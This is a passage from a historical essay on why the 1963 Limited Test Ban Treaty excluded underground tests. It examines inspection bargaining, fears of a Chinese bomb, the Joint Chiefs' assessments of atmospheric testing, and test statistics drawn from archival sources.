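A later estimate put the factor at 70, which would make the same test look like about 1.4 kilotons, still very small. The adviser said inspectors would have to make about 1,715 visits a year to check every Soviet tremor down to half a kiloton. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

The estimated number of earthquakes was far too high. Soviet scientists had challenged it, and even some air force scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that the error survived for years. Project Vela, an American research programme, exposed it in 1962. According to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a report in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had only a half to a third as many of these earthquakes as expected. Scientists had also learned to reduce background noise by putting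 seismometers in deep wells or linking many of them together.

This finding changed the American plans. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records that in late July 1962 Kennedy understood he could cut the number of stations inside the Soviet Union from 19 to 5, and the number worldwide from 180 to 50. One of his advisers said that the smaller network would detect explosions only down to 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock that muffles the signal, compared with an estimated one kiloton for the Geneva system.

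### From twenty inspections to none

The two sides spent three years bargaining over how many sites of suspicious tremors foreigners could visit each year. The figures below are for visits to the Soviet Union.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| August 1962 | number left open | none |
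| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | number left open | none |

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a rule that 20 per cent of unidentified tremors above magnitude 4.75 should be inspected. The government expected about 100 such tremors a year. By March 1963 its scientists expected about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0. They could identify 20 for certain, had some evidence that another 75 were earthquakes, and could not identify the remaining 75. The old rule would have required 15 inspections, but the government now asked for 7. It hoped to rule out many of the unidentified tremors because they were in remote places or deep water, or because intelligence gave no cause for suspicion.

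A simple calculation shows what was at stake between 7 and 3. Suppose that in one year the Soviet Union carried out 5 secret tests among 75 unidentified earthquakes. Suppose also that inspectors picked their sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached it. With *n* visits, the chance of catching at least one test is

1 − (ways to choose *n* of the 75 earthquakes) ÷ (ways to choose *n* of all 80 tremors).

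That comes to 38 per cent for 7 visits, 28 per cent for 5 and 18 per cent for 3. Good intelligence would improve these odds. But Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation in Geneva, thought an inspection had only a very small chance of success even at the right place. If he was right, all three figures are much too high. Still, even an 18 per cent chance of public exposure might deter a government that had a lot to lose.

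Khrushchev said he had again offered two or three inspections in December 1962 because the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and his interpreter supported him. Kennedy then authorised his disarmament chief, William Foster, to accept five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering even three.

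The two sides disagreed about more than the number of visits. Both governments had accepted sealed automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, in place of foreign staff, but the Soviet Union offered three and the Americans wanted eight to ten. According to the National Academies, they had also not agreed how an inspection would work. The Americans wanted elaborate procedures, and the Soviet government had shown little sign of granting the access these required. A compromise on five visits might therefore have led straight to another argument.

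Khrushchev's fear of spies seems to have been genuine. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that the West wanted inspections to send spies into the Soviet Union. A few months earlier, Soviet security had arrested Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West secrets about Soviet missiles. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He had grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country.

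### Kennedy's case and McNamara's

On 26 July 1963, the day after negotiators initialled the treaty, Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told Americans that it banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police". He said the treaty could reduce tension and lead to wider agreements, and could free the world from the dangers of fallout, which reached people in countries that had never consented to the tests. He said it could also help keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and could make the United States safer than unlimited testing would, because without limits both sides would keep improving their weapons.

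Kennedy admitted that the United States might not detect every test the treaty banned, such as those millions of miles out in space. But he argued that it could build a system to detect them, and that a country would gain little from an expensive secret test in space when it could test legally underground. This is a good argument for the partial ban, but it depends on underground testing being a substitute. The critics' and defenders' explanations overlap here, because when an alternative is permitted, states give up less by accepting a ban and have less reason to break it.

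McNamara compared the treaty with what would happen without one. He told Kennedy in July 1962 that even a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead in small, efficient weapons and a ban would slow both sides. In April 1963 he told his colleagues that the risk to the country was greater without a treaty than with one. Foster added that the Soviet government could never be sure how small a test the Americans could detect, so it would have to be cautious even about tests that might escape notice.

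Senator Thomas Dodd rejected this reasoning in a public exchange with Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy. Fisher accepted that the Soviet Union might get away with some tests under a comprehensive ban but thought the arms race was more dangerous. Dodd replied that such a ban would not stop the arms race if the Soviet Union could still test in secret, perhaps until it had a decisive new weapon. They disagreed mainly about how much a country could learn from a few small hidden tests. Seaborg's fellow commissioner Leland Haworth had told Kennedy that cheating could not give the Soviet Union a decisive technical advance, though it would help keep its laboratories active.

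Dodd's support for a partial ban is strong evidence that detection mattered. He had fought the comprehensive treaty because he thought the Soviet Union could cheat. In May 1963 he joined Senator Hubert Humphrey in proposing a Senate resolution for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which would be much easier to check.

### Did both sides prefer to keep testing underground?

If both governments had badly wanted a comprehensive ban, they probably would not have lost it over two or three visits a year.

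Several American officials wanted to keep underground tests. John McCone, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed in January 1959 to ban atmospheric tests and allow underground ones until the two sides had solved the problem of detecting them. In October 1961 Seaborg planned to continue underground tests, partly to improve the technique in case atmospheric tests were banned. By the summer of 1963 the Joint Chiefs had declared a comprehensive ban incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided adequate inspections, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that August, Kennedy (1963) reassured senators that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress" and reminded them that the United States had more experience of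 underground testing than anyone else.

The Americans also kept some of their demands for political reasons. In July 1962, Dean told reporters that the Vela findings might make stations inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. The Office of the Historian records that Washington corrected him the same day. Two weeks later, Kennedy asked whether the data from international monitoring of the stations mattered. Foster answered that the monitoring mattered for political reasons rather than for its data, and agreed that the government could drop it if it had to.

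Congress was a large part of those politics. A treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and in *Letter from Rep. Holifield and Sen. Jackson to President Kennedy, July 25* (1962), Holifield and Jackson warned Kennedy that the new seismic findings were too preliminary to justify any change in the American position. Kennedy may have been willing to give up underground tests but unable to get a comprehensive treaty ratified. His private readiness to settle for five inspections and McNamara's advice that a comprehensive ban would leave the United States ahead both suggest that he was willing.

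The Soviet government does not seem to have consistently wanted to keep testing underground. It rejected a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Dean predicted the 1962 refusal, reasoning that the Soviet leaders knew the Americans were far ahead in underground testing. Yet by July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn all his offers of inspection, and Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation in Moscow, told Kimball and Boese that the Americans could not reach any of the Soviet geophysicists they knew. The Soviet government had evidently decided not to discuss underground tests seriously, and its long resistance to a partial ban suggests that its main reason was to keep inspectors out.

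If detection had been the only obstacle, better seismology should have brought the two sides together. It did help to reduce the American demand from about 20 inspections to 7, which would be odd if Kennedy had simply wanted an excuse to keep testing. But the Soviet government took the same findings as proof that inspections were unnecessary. Underground tests were the hardest to ban because they were difficult to detect, and Soviet secrecy and opposition in Washington explain why neither government was prepared to concede much to include them.

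## The view that the treaty was aimed at new nuclear powers

For years Khrushchev refused to ban atmospheric tests alone, but in July 1963 he proposed it himself. Detection can't explain why he changed his mind, because such tests had been easy to detect all along. But by 1963 he was quarrelling openly with China, his country's largest ally, and China was building a bomb. Kennedy was also worried about it. The two leaders may have wanted the treaty mainly to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, or at least to make it awkward for them to do so.

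On this view, the three powers may still have had important things to learn from atmospheric tests but cared more about stopping newcomers. Evidence that American designers badly wanted more of these tests would count heavily against Zhou's explanation, but not against this one. This view would be much weaker if the leaders had cared little whether new nuclear powers joined the treaty, or had expected the treaty to make no difference to those powers.

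### A cheap way to stop a fourth power

In the mid-1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats argued that a test ban would keep others out, since nobody could develop a bomb without testing it. The National Security Archive describes a letter of 28 March 1958 in which Philip Farley, the State Department's specialist on atomic energy, wrote that the Soviet leaders probably did see a ban as a "relatively cheap way" to stop a fourth country from getting the bomb, or at least to hinder it. A ban could also interfere with American nuclear cooperation with NATO allies and help Moscow refuse if China or its other allies asked for nuclear weapons.

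Farley was right that China would be a problem, though he was guessing at another government's motives and wasn't writing about a ban that allowed underground tests. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), the Soviet Union had promised China a sample atomic bomb, but the two countries' aid agreement began to break down in June 1959 and the bomb never arrived.

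The word "cheap" suggests that this explanation and Zhou's could both be true. Leaders have more reason to try to hold others back with a ban if they give up little themselves.

### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, which he called the greatest possible danger. But a month earlier, McNamara had told him it was unlikely that every country able to build a bomb would do so within ten years, because bombs were expensive and other governments would object.

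Kennedy was more specific in private, telling the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the primary purpose of the test ban talks was to "halt or delay" China's bomb. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s, and said a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful".

This is the best evidence for the view, because Kennedy was talking in secret to his own advisers. But some of them distrusted a test ban and feared China, so he may have presented the treaty as a measure against the Chinese bomb to win their support.

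Soon after the meeting, Harriman wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet leaders dreaded a nuclear-armed West Germany as much as the Americans dreaded a nuclear-armed China. He suggested that the two governments could reach an understanding about both, and that together they could force China to stop developing nuclear weapons, if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear plants.

The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs in February how to make China sign a test ban. In April the Chiefs delivered a list of options ranging from propaganda to blockade, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised against open force, partly because China might not honor a treaty it signed under duress, but thought any such measures would work better with Soviet approval. In May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to exchange views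 about China privately, but Dobrynin declined.

Kennedy tried again during the Moscow talks, instructing Harriman on 15 July to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or would accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and would not agree to isolate China while France was holding out against the test ban. He also played down the danger, saying that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because those who lacked them shouted the loudest.

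The Americans went on making plans without him. On 31 July, six days after the negotiators initialled the treaty, a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese plants with conventional weapons. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and wondered whether the planes carrying 300 to 500 men would be shot down. Bundy later dismissed such discussions as talk, but Burr and Richelson show that the Joint Chiefs completed a bombing plan that December. The American government would have had less need for such a plan if it had expected the treaty to stop China.

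Historians disagree about whether Kennedy also wanted to drive China and the Soviet Union further apart. Wang (2020), in *The Monolith Cracking*, lists several who think he used the test ban to do so, including Gordon Chang and Lorenz Lüthi. Wang argues that Kennedy wanted to exploit the quarrel without making it worse, because Moscow could restrain China only if it still had some influence there. Kennedy's approaches to Khrushchev fit this account, although a joint attack on China would have left Moscow with little influence in Beijing.

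### Why Khrushchev agreed

On 18 July Harriman cabled Washington that he was beginning to understand why Khrushchev wanted a test ban at that moment. He wrote, in a telegram quoted by the Office of the Historian, that Khrushchev cared most about his struggle with China for leadership of the communist movement. Because China would not join the treaty, Harriman reasoned, Khrushchev would persuade as many countries as possible to sign and so isolate China on an issue that poorer countries felt strongly about. A few days later, Gromyko's outspoken wife also linked the treaty to China, telling the American ambassador at a reception that it would be a way to call China to account when it held its first test.

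Khrushchev could want China isolated and still refuse to help the Americans destroy its nuclear plants. A Chinese test in the atmosphere might even help him, since it would put China in the wrong with the governments whose support the Soviet Union and China both wanted. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was also in Moscow that July for bitter talks about doctrine. Some Soviet leaders were already dismayed by the quarrel, and they would not have forgiven Khrushchev for plotting with Washington against another communist country.

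The negotiations over Article IV show how sensitive the subject was. Harriman arrived with a draft that let a party withdraw if another country's nuclear explosions threatened its interests. The Americans thought this could mean Chinese tests, while the Soviet delegation took it to mean French ones. Gromyko refused to mention explosions, possibly because doing so would have suggested that Washington was pressing Moscow to do something about China. The two sides compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events". Both delegations therefore had other countries' tests in mind, and the Americans wanted to be able to withdraw if the treaty failed to prevent them.

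Khrushchev also had reasons unrelated to China. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the first meeting by talking about the burden of military spending. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs on 30 July that he probably wanted to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons and embarrass China, but also to ease tension in Europe so that he could cut defence spending.

### West Germany and the multilateral force

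Soviet leaders feared a nuclear West Germany more than any other new nuclear power. They objected to the multilateral force, an American proposal for a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control, because they saw it as a step towards a German bomb. The Americans meant it to keep West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons from building their own, by giving them a share in decisions. When Bundy raised China in May, Dobrynin replied that the multilateral force made it harder for his government to deal with Chinese ambitions.

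Some Americans were willing to trade the force away. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, argued that Moscow would never act against China's nuclear plants unless Washington dropped the force or changed it substantially. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving it up as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy didn't press the point, though he let Harriman use the force as a bargaining chip in Moscow.

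In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Germany rather than China was the main Soviet concern all along. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said in the late 1960s that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

The diplomat was talking about a later treaty, and the test ban dealt with only part of the German problem. West Germany would have needed tests to develop its own bomb, and its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was bitter that Washington had not consulted him about the ban. But the multilateral force would have used American weapons that already worked, and the 1963 treaty did not prevent it. If Khrushchev's main purpose had been to keep Germans away from nuclear weapons, he would probably have held out for an end to the plan for the force.

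### How rivals gain by keeping others out

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why two enemies might work together against their own allies. They were writing mainly about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

Each superpower might like only its own friends to have the bomb, but Coe explains in a discussion published by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) that if one lets its friends have nuclear weapons, the other will do the same. Neither then gains much of an advantage, and both lose influence over allies that no longer depend on them. Coe cites Kennedy's worry that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb.

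Invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a superpower gains or loses these points each year:

| Who lets allies have the bomb? | Points for this superpower |
|---|---|
| Only this superpower | 5 |
| Neither | −1, the cost of policing others |
| Both | −4 |
| Only its rival | −10 |

In any single year, each does better by arming its friends, whatever the other does. But over 15 years, two superpowers that both hold back lose 15 points each. If one of them arms its allies and the other takes *n* years to respond, the first collects

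5*n* − 4(15 − *n*) = 9*n* − 60.

This is better than −15 only if *n* is more than 5. So the two can keep the bargain as long as each expects the other to respond fairly quickly.

Each superpower has to give up the chance to strengthen its own side with nuclear-armed allies. It also has to help coerce countries that refuse to comply, even friendly ones. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers can manage this only if most countries comply willingly, because those countries would rather go without the bomb than live among nuclear-armed neighbours. They call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off.

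The 1963 treaty fits this theory only in part. Coe counts it among the early signs that American policy was changing. But he and Vaynman wrote that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw substantial advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev made the sacrifices the theory requires in the Moscow talks. Kennedy kept the multilateral force, and Khrushchev would not act against China. They did give up the right to help their allies test in the atmosphere. But Kennedy was so keen for France to sign that he hinted at help that would make its atmospheric tests unnecessary, and de Gaulle declined it.

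Nuti accepts that trouble with allies may have contributed to the change, but doubts that it was the main cause. He thinks the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other, and that their opposition to new nuclear powers followed partly from this. Their rivalry also limited what they could enforce. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that a world with two superpowers gave countries resisting non-proliferation ways to escape pressure. Even the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had to accept the newcomers of the early 1960s. As *The Nuclear Club* recounts, it closed the list of official nuclear powers on 1 January 1967, with France and China on it.

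### Could a partial ban stop anyone?

In March 1959, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission was pressing for a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Macmillan thought it unwise to permit underground tests because of "Nth power development", meaning the arrival of one new nuclear power after another. A newcomer could use underground tests to develop its bomb.

The 1963 treaty left that gap open, and Kennedy's advisers had doubted that even a comprehensive ban would be enough to stop new nuclear powers. In February 1963, analysts at Foster's disarmament agency concluded that a test ban would do little to stop them, though it would improve the chances of agreeing on other measures. The analysts hoped, wrongly, that it might press France and China to stop testing early. McNamara considered a comprehensive ban necessary but not sufficient, and did not expect China to sign. Ray Cline, a senior CIA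 official, had predicted in October 1962 that China would go ahead and that Moscow would lack the leverage to stop it. Some advisers recognised that a newcomer could get round a partial ban by testing underground, but thought the ban was worth trying.

By the summer of 1963, it was also very late to stop China. American analysts mistakenly believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they watched the wrong plant. China's uranium plant at Lanzhou was only months from producing enough material for a weapon, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

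A small chance of success can still be worth taking. Leaving aside a treaty's other benefits, a leader gains by signing if

chance that the ban stops a newcomer × value of stopping it > loss from giving up the tests.

Suppose that stopping China from building a bomb was worth 100 points to the United States. If atmospheric tests were worth 3 points, giving them up made sense as long as the treaty had a better than 3 per cent chance of stopping China. If they were worth 40 points, the chance had to be better than 40 per cent, and few of Kennedy's advisers seem to have been that hopeful. So if fear of the Chinese bomb was Kennedy's deciding reason, he must also have thought he was giving up fairly little, which means this explanation depends partly on Zhou's.

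Kennedy's behaviour also suggests that he had reasons for wanting the treaty other than restraining new nuclear powers. He said in January that a treaty without China would mean little, but in July he accepted one. In June he told Macmillan that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. He evidently thought the treaty worth having even if it lasted only a year or two.

### Self-interest or public good?

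Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb was partly selfish. American officials expected the bomb to impress China's neighbours, loosen their ties with Washington and make it harder for the United States to intervene in Asia. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Maddux and Macdonald quote, argues that the United States has generally opposed new nuclear powers for its own strategic reasons, and that benefits to everyone else were "welcome by-products".

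The US government was also less worried about friendly countries' nuclear programs. The disarmament agency's analysts considered timing a withdrawal clause so that France could finish its tests before China had really started. In 1961 the State Department's chief planner, George McGhee, suggested helping India explode a bomb before China did. Rusk vetoed the idea, calling it "a jungle path from which I see no exit."

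Rusk's objection points to an argument that non-proliferation is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. CIA analysts had argued early that year that even a few more nuclear powers would make every crisis more dangerous and a desperate act more likely. Countries without the bomb share that danger. Many could also hope to avoid an expensive arms race with their neighbours if none of them started one.

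Some people doubt that new nuclear powers posed much danger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, so that "more may be better". Khrushchev had said much the same about China. Robert Johnson, who studied the Chinese bomb for the State Department in 1963, concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to attack than the United States. But Johnson was writing about one weak nuclear power facing a much stronger one. His argument is less reassuring when applied to 20 nuclear powers, some with hostile neighbours and no reliable way to protect their weapons from a surprise attack.

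Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons probably served the three powers' own interests and those of most other countries. The stronger complaint is about the 1963 treaty's terms, which asked countries without the bomb to give up the simplest way of testing one. In return, those countries got less fallout and perhaps fewer nuclear-armed neighbours, but the three powers did not promise to give up any weapons.

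## Did the three powers still need tests in the atmosphere?

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote two secret papers about the ban in the summer of 1963. On 16 July, the day after the Moscow talks began, they called such a treaty "militarily disadvantageous". On 12 August, a week after the signing, they supported the treaty. The papers are the best evidence for judging Zhou's claim that the Americans already had the essential data, and a fair guide to what the Americans thought the Soviet Union knew.

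### What the Joint Chiefs expected to lose

The July paper was a top-secret memorandum to McNamara, which the State Department has since published. In it the Chiefs listed what the United States could no longer test properly:

- bombs of 10 to 100 megatons
- the electromagnetic pulse and other effects that might disable American missiles in their silos
- the reliability of American missiles in getting through Soviet defences
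- the design and reliability of a missile defence system
- the effects of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield

Most of these questions are about what a nuclear explosion does to its surroundings, and only the first is mainly about how to build a bomb. The question about the silos was probably the most important, because the United States relied on its missiles surviving a Soviet attack so that it could strike back. The Chiefs wanted tests to reduce doubt about whether the missiles would survive.

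The Chiefs thought the Soviet Union would lose less. They believed it probably knew more than the United States about very large bombs, the pulse, and how to build and penetrate missile defences. The United States had more experience of underground testing, but the Chiefs called this only an initial advantage.

The Chiefs also expected atmospheric tests to become more useful with time, because they thought progress would depend increasingly on testing whole weapons in conditions like those of combat. Such a test means firing a missile and letting its warhead explode at the end of its flight, which can't be done underground. An American submarine had carried out one such test, in May 1962. If the Chiefs were right, the ban's small effect on weapons development in 1963 would grow over time.

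This evidence comes close to refuting Zhou's view. The Chiefs named specific questions, and underground tests could not answer all of them. But they didn't name any weapon the United States would have to abandon, and they admitted that the size of the disadvantage was hard to assess. They preferred the partial treaty to a comprehensive ban, and concluded that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify the partial treaty, so Kennedy could still defend it on nonmilitary grounds.

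### Why they supported the treaty in August

Before their second assessment, the Joint Chiefs of Staff consulted the weapons laboratories, the CIA and several government departments, and set aside their earlier positions. They gave that assessment in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*.

| Subject | 16 July | 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Very high yields | The ban could prolong the Soviet lead | The United States could not catch up, but the Chiefs had never thought the highest yields important |
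| Missile defence | The ban would prevent important tests | The American system did not depend on atmospheric tests, though more of them would improve it |
| Weapons effects | The ban would prevent important tests | Knowledge was incomplete, and only banned tests could fill some of the gaps |
| Soviet cheating | It could bring the Soviet Union military gains | It was a fairly minor danger if the United States took precautions |
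| Overall | Militarily disadvantageous | Disadvantageous, but acceptable |

The Chiefs can't have learned much about nuclear explosions in four weeks, but they now had a final text, and they were satisfied with its clause letting the United States withdraw on three months' notice. The treaty might also deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. The Chiefs judged these possibilities important enough to "offset the foreseeable technological disadvantages".

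They were also under pressure. According to the National Security Archive, their opposition in the Senate hearings would have doomed the treaty. In July they had the usual military reason to exaggerate the losses, but in August they had a reason to play them down. The claims they made both times are therefore the most reliable. They said that the Soviet Union led at the highest yields, and that the United States still had things to learn about weapons effects that underground tests could not show.

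The August paper leaves some doubt about whether missile defence needed atmospheric tests. The Chiefs said that the American system didn't depend on them, but also that the Soviet Union might know things about blackout that the United States didn't. Blackout happens when a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere disturbs the air so much that radar cannot see through it. A defending country could cause it with its own warheads. McNamara assured the Senate that American warheads would very probably destroy incoming ones, but that left open whether the radars would still be able to find the next wave.

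The change over very large bombs matters less. The Chiefs put them first on their list in July, but in August they said they had not regarded the highest yields as important in the past. American forces already had megaton weapons that the Chiefs considered adequate. In July, the Chiefs seem to have been objecting to losing tests for bombs they had never much wanted.

### The four safeguards

The Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards:

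1. a comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests
2. modern laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists
3. the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly
4. better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate on 11 September that the administration intended to do all of this. The transcript is in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

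The government kept its word on underground testing and carried out hundreds of tests over the next three decades. It also paid to stay ready to test in the atmosphere. By 1965, the United States could drop test bombs from aircraft and launch some missiles within two months of an order, according to a planning directive from the Atomic Energy Commission's Nevada Operations Office, which supported such tests. Crews practised for these tests. Because the treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, they could have been ready before the United States was legally free to resume testing in the atmosphere.

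In October 1968 the US government shifted the emphasis of its test preparations from bombs dropped by aircraft to high-altitude tests of warheads, for missile defence and other uses. Five years after the treaty, American planners evidently still wanted to see what a nuclear explosion would do high above the ground, but they seem to have cared less about resuming ordinary air drops.

The readiness programme also made the ban easier for the United States to accept. It kept open the option of resuming atmospheric tests, so the country did not have to be certain in 1963 that it would never want them again.

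### How far ahead were the Americans?

Some government scientists had thought since 1958 that the United States could safely stop testing altogether. That March, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported to the National Security Council that by the end of the year the country should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon. The panel also said that designers would not by then have finished developing smaller and lighter weapons, or "clean" ones that produce less fallout.

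In November Bethe went further, telling the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield". He said small weapons could still be improved, but that this wasn't critically important. He also thought a long moratorium would hurt the United States less than the Soviet Union, because the Americans better understood what happens inside an exploding bomb.

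Bethe wanted a test ban, and the White House science advisers were gathering arguments to persuade Eisenhower. But a panel that Kennedy appointed in the summer of 1961, led by Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford, reached a similar conclusion. It saw no urgent need to resume testing and thought the United States would keep some technical superiority for a while without it. The Joint Chiefs strongly criticised the report, and McNamara had argued in May that new tests would make American weapons cheaper and more effective.

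Both panels were considering a ban on all tests. If they were right, a ban on atmospheric tests alone should have done even less harm. But the panels reported before the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962. By August 1963 the Chiefs had evidence that the Soviet Union was ahead at high yields, about even at intermediate ones and somewhat behind at low ones. It had eroded part of the American lead by testing more.

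A country's need for tests depends partly on what its rival is doing. In the summer of 1961 the United States could easily have done without atmospheric tests, as long as the Soviet Union did too. Once the Soviet series began, American officials wanted tests of their own. On 8 September 1961 the head of the military agency responsible for effects testing asked for work on blackout, the absorption of radio waves and the electromagnetic pulse, possibly including a large explosion at high altitude. His message appears in an official chronology in an archive of Marshall Islands nuclear documents kept by the advocacy group ICAAD. The United States carried out high-altitude tests in 1962, but the pulse was still on the Chiefs' list in July 1963.

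This also means that a country gives up less by joining a ban than by pausing alone, because a joint ban removes the need for tests it wanted only because the other was testing.

### Teller's objections

Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1958, never accepted that the United States could safely stop testing. That September he told officials that Livermore was especially interested in small weapons and had several to test before the moratorium began. He said that nobody knew what the Soviet Union had done at low yields, and that it could go on testing in secret by muffling the explosions. He wanted any partial ban to allow underground tests below a certain size, or those too small to detect.

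The 1963 treaty gave Teller more than this, because it allowed underground tests of any size. Livermore could therefore have done its most pressing design work of 1958 underground. But by 1963 Teller was most worried about missile defence, where underground tests were a poorer substitute for atmospheric ones, and he opposed the treaty.

Fulbright told the Senate that every witness but one believed the United States had nuclear superiority. He dismissed the exception with the words "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller." His answer was weaker than it sounded, because a country can have many more bombs than its rival and still not know whether its radars will work after a nuclear explosion. In their August statement, the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguished a lead in technology from overall superiority, which also depends on how many weapons a country has and how it can deliver them. They thought the United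 States was behind in some technologies but clearly ahead overall in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war.

Teller was probably wrong that the ban would endanger the United States. But he and the Chiefs were right that it would stop Americans from learning some things they had good reason to want to know.

### The test counts

Before the treaty, the three powers tested far more in the atmosphere than underground, and afterwards they tested only underground. The figures in this table come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

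| Tests | Up to 1962 | 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, atmospheric | 213 | 4 | 0 |
| American, underground | 89 | 43 | 683 |
| Soviet, atmospheric | 219 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet, underground | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| British, atmospheric | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| British, underground | 2 | 0 | 22 |

The four American atmospheric tests of 1963 match a group of safety experiments that May and June, which were not intended to cause a nuclear explosion. Counts also vary a little between sources. Norris and Cochran (1994) list 1,051 American tests in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, while Fedchenko lists 1,032. The later Soviet total includes explosions for peaceful purposes, so it overstates the number of weapon tests.

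Some early "underground" tests would have been illegal under the treaty. The cover of the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2000) shows the crater from a test named Sedan. In that test, in July 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a 104-kiloton bomb 635 feet underground, which threw out 12 million tons of earth. The rule engineers later used to contain explosions would have required a depth of 400 × 104^(1/3) ≈ 1,880 feet for a bomb of that size.

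Fieldhouse and Norris report in *Nuclear explosions* that by the signing on 5 August 1963, the United States had carried out 115 underground tests, and the Soviet Union and Britain two each. The Atomic Energy Commission had told Stone of only one Soviet underground test, but later lists show one in 1961 and another in 1962.

The American advantage was also recent. Of the 115 American underground tests, 93 took place from mid-September 1961 onwards. The laboratories had learned to run a large underground programme in less than two years, partly because Seaborg had wanted to improve the technique in case atmospheric tests were banned.

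The two superpowers' testing changed in very different ways after the treaty. The United States lost its atmospheric tests but otherwise continued much as before, carrying out about 45 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1970, close to its number for 1963. The Soviet Union had set off 136 atmospheric explosions in 1961 and 1962. It then tested nothing in 1963 and only nine times in 1964, and it averaged about 16 tests a year from 1964 to 1970.

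That drop could mean that the Soviet Union had finished most of the work it wanted to do or that it could not yet do much of that work underground, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

### What Soviet designers thought

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought his country could do without many of its tests. He had moral reasons for wanting this to be true, since he had calculated that fallout would kill thousands of people for every megaton exploded, but he also had technical proposals.

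In March 1958 Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests, but he soon ordered preparations to resume them. Sakharov objected. According to a page of his memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he suggested instead that designers rework the bombs awaiting tests so that the armed forces could deploy them untested. He also suggested that the government drop its doctrine that nobody could adopt an untested device, and spend more on computers and on experiments that imitated parts of an explosion. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

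Sakharov's list shows that a leading designer thought full-scale tests were often unnecessary. His view was unusual, since he had to argue against a rule that every weapon needed a full-scale test.

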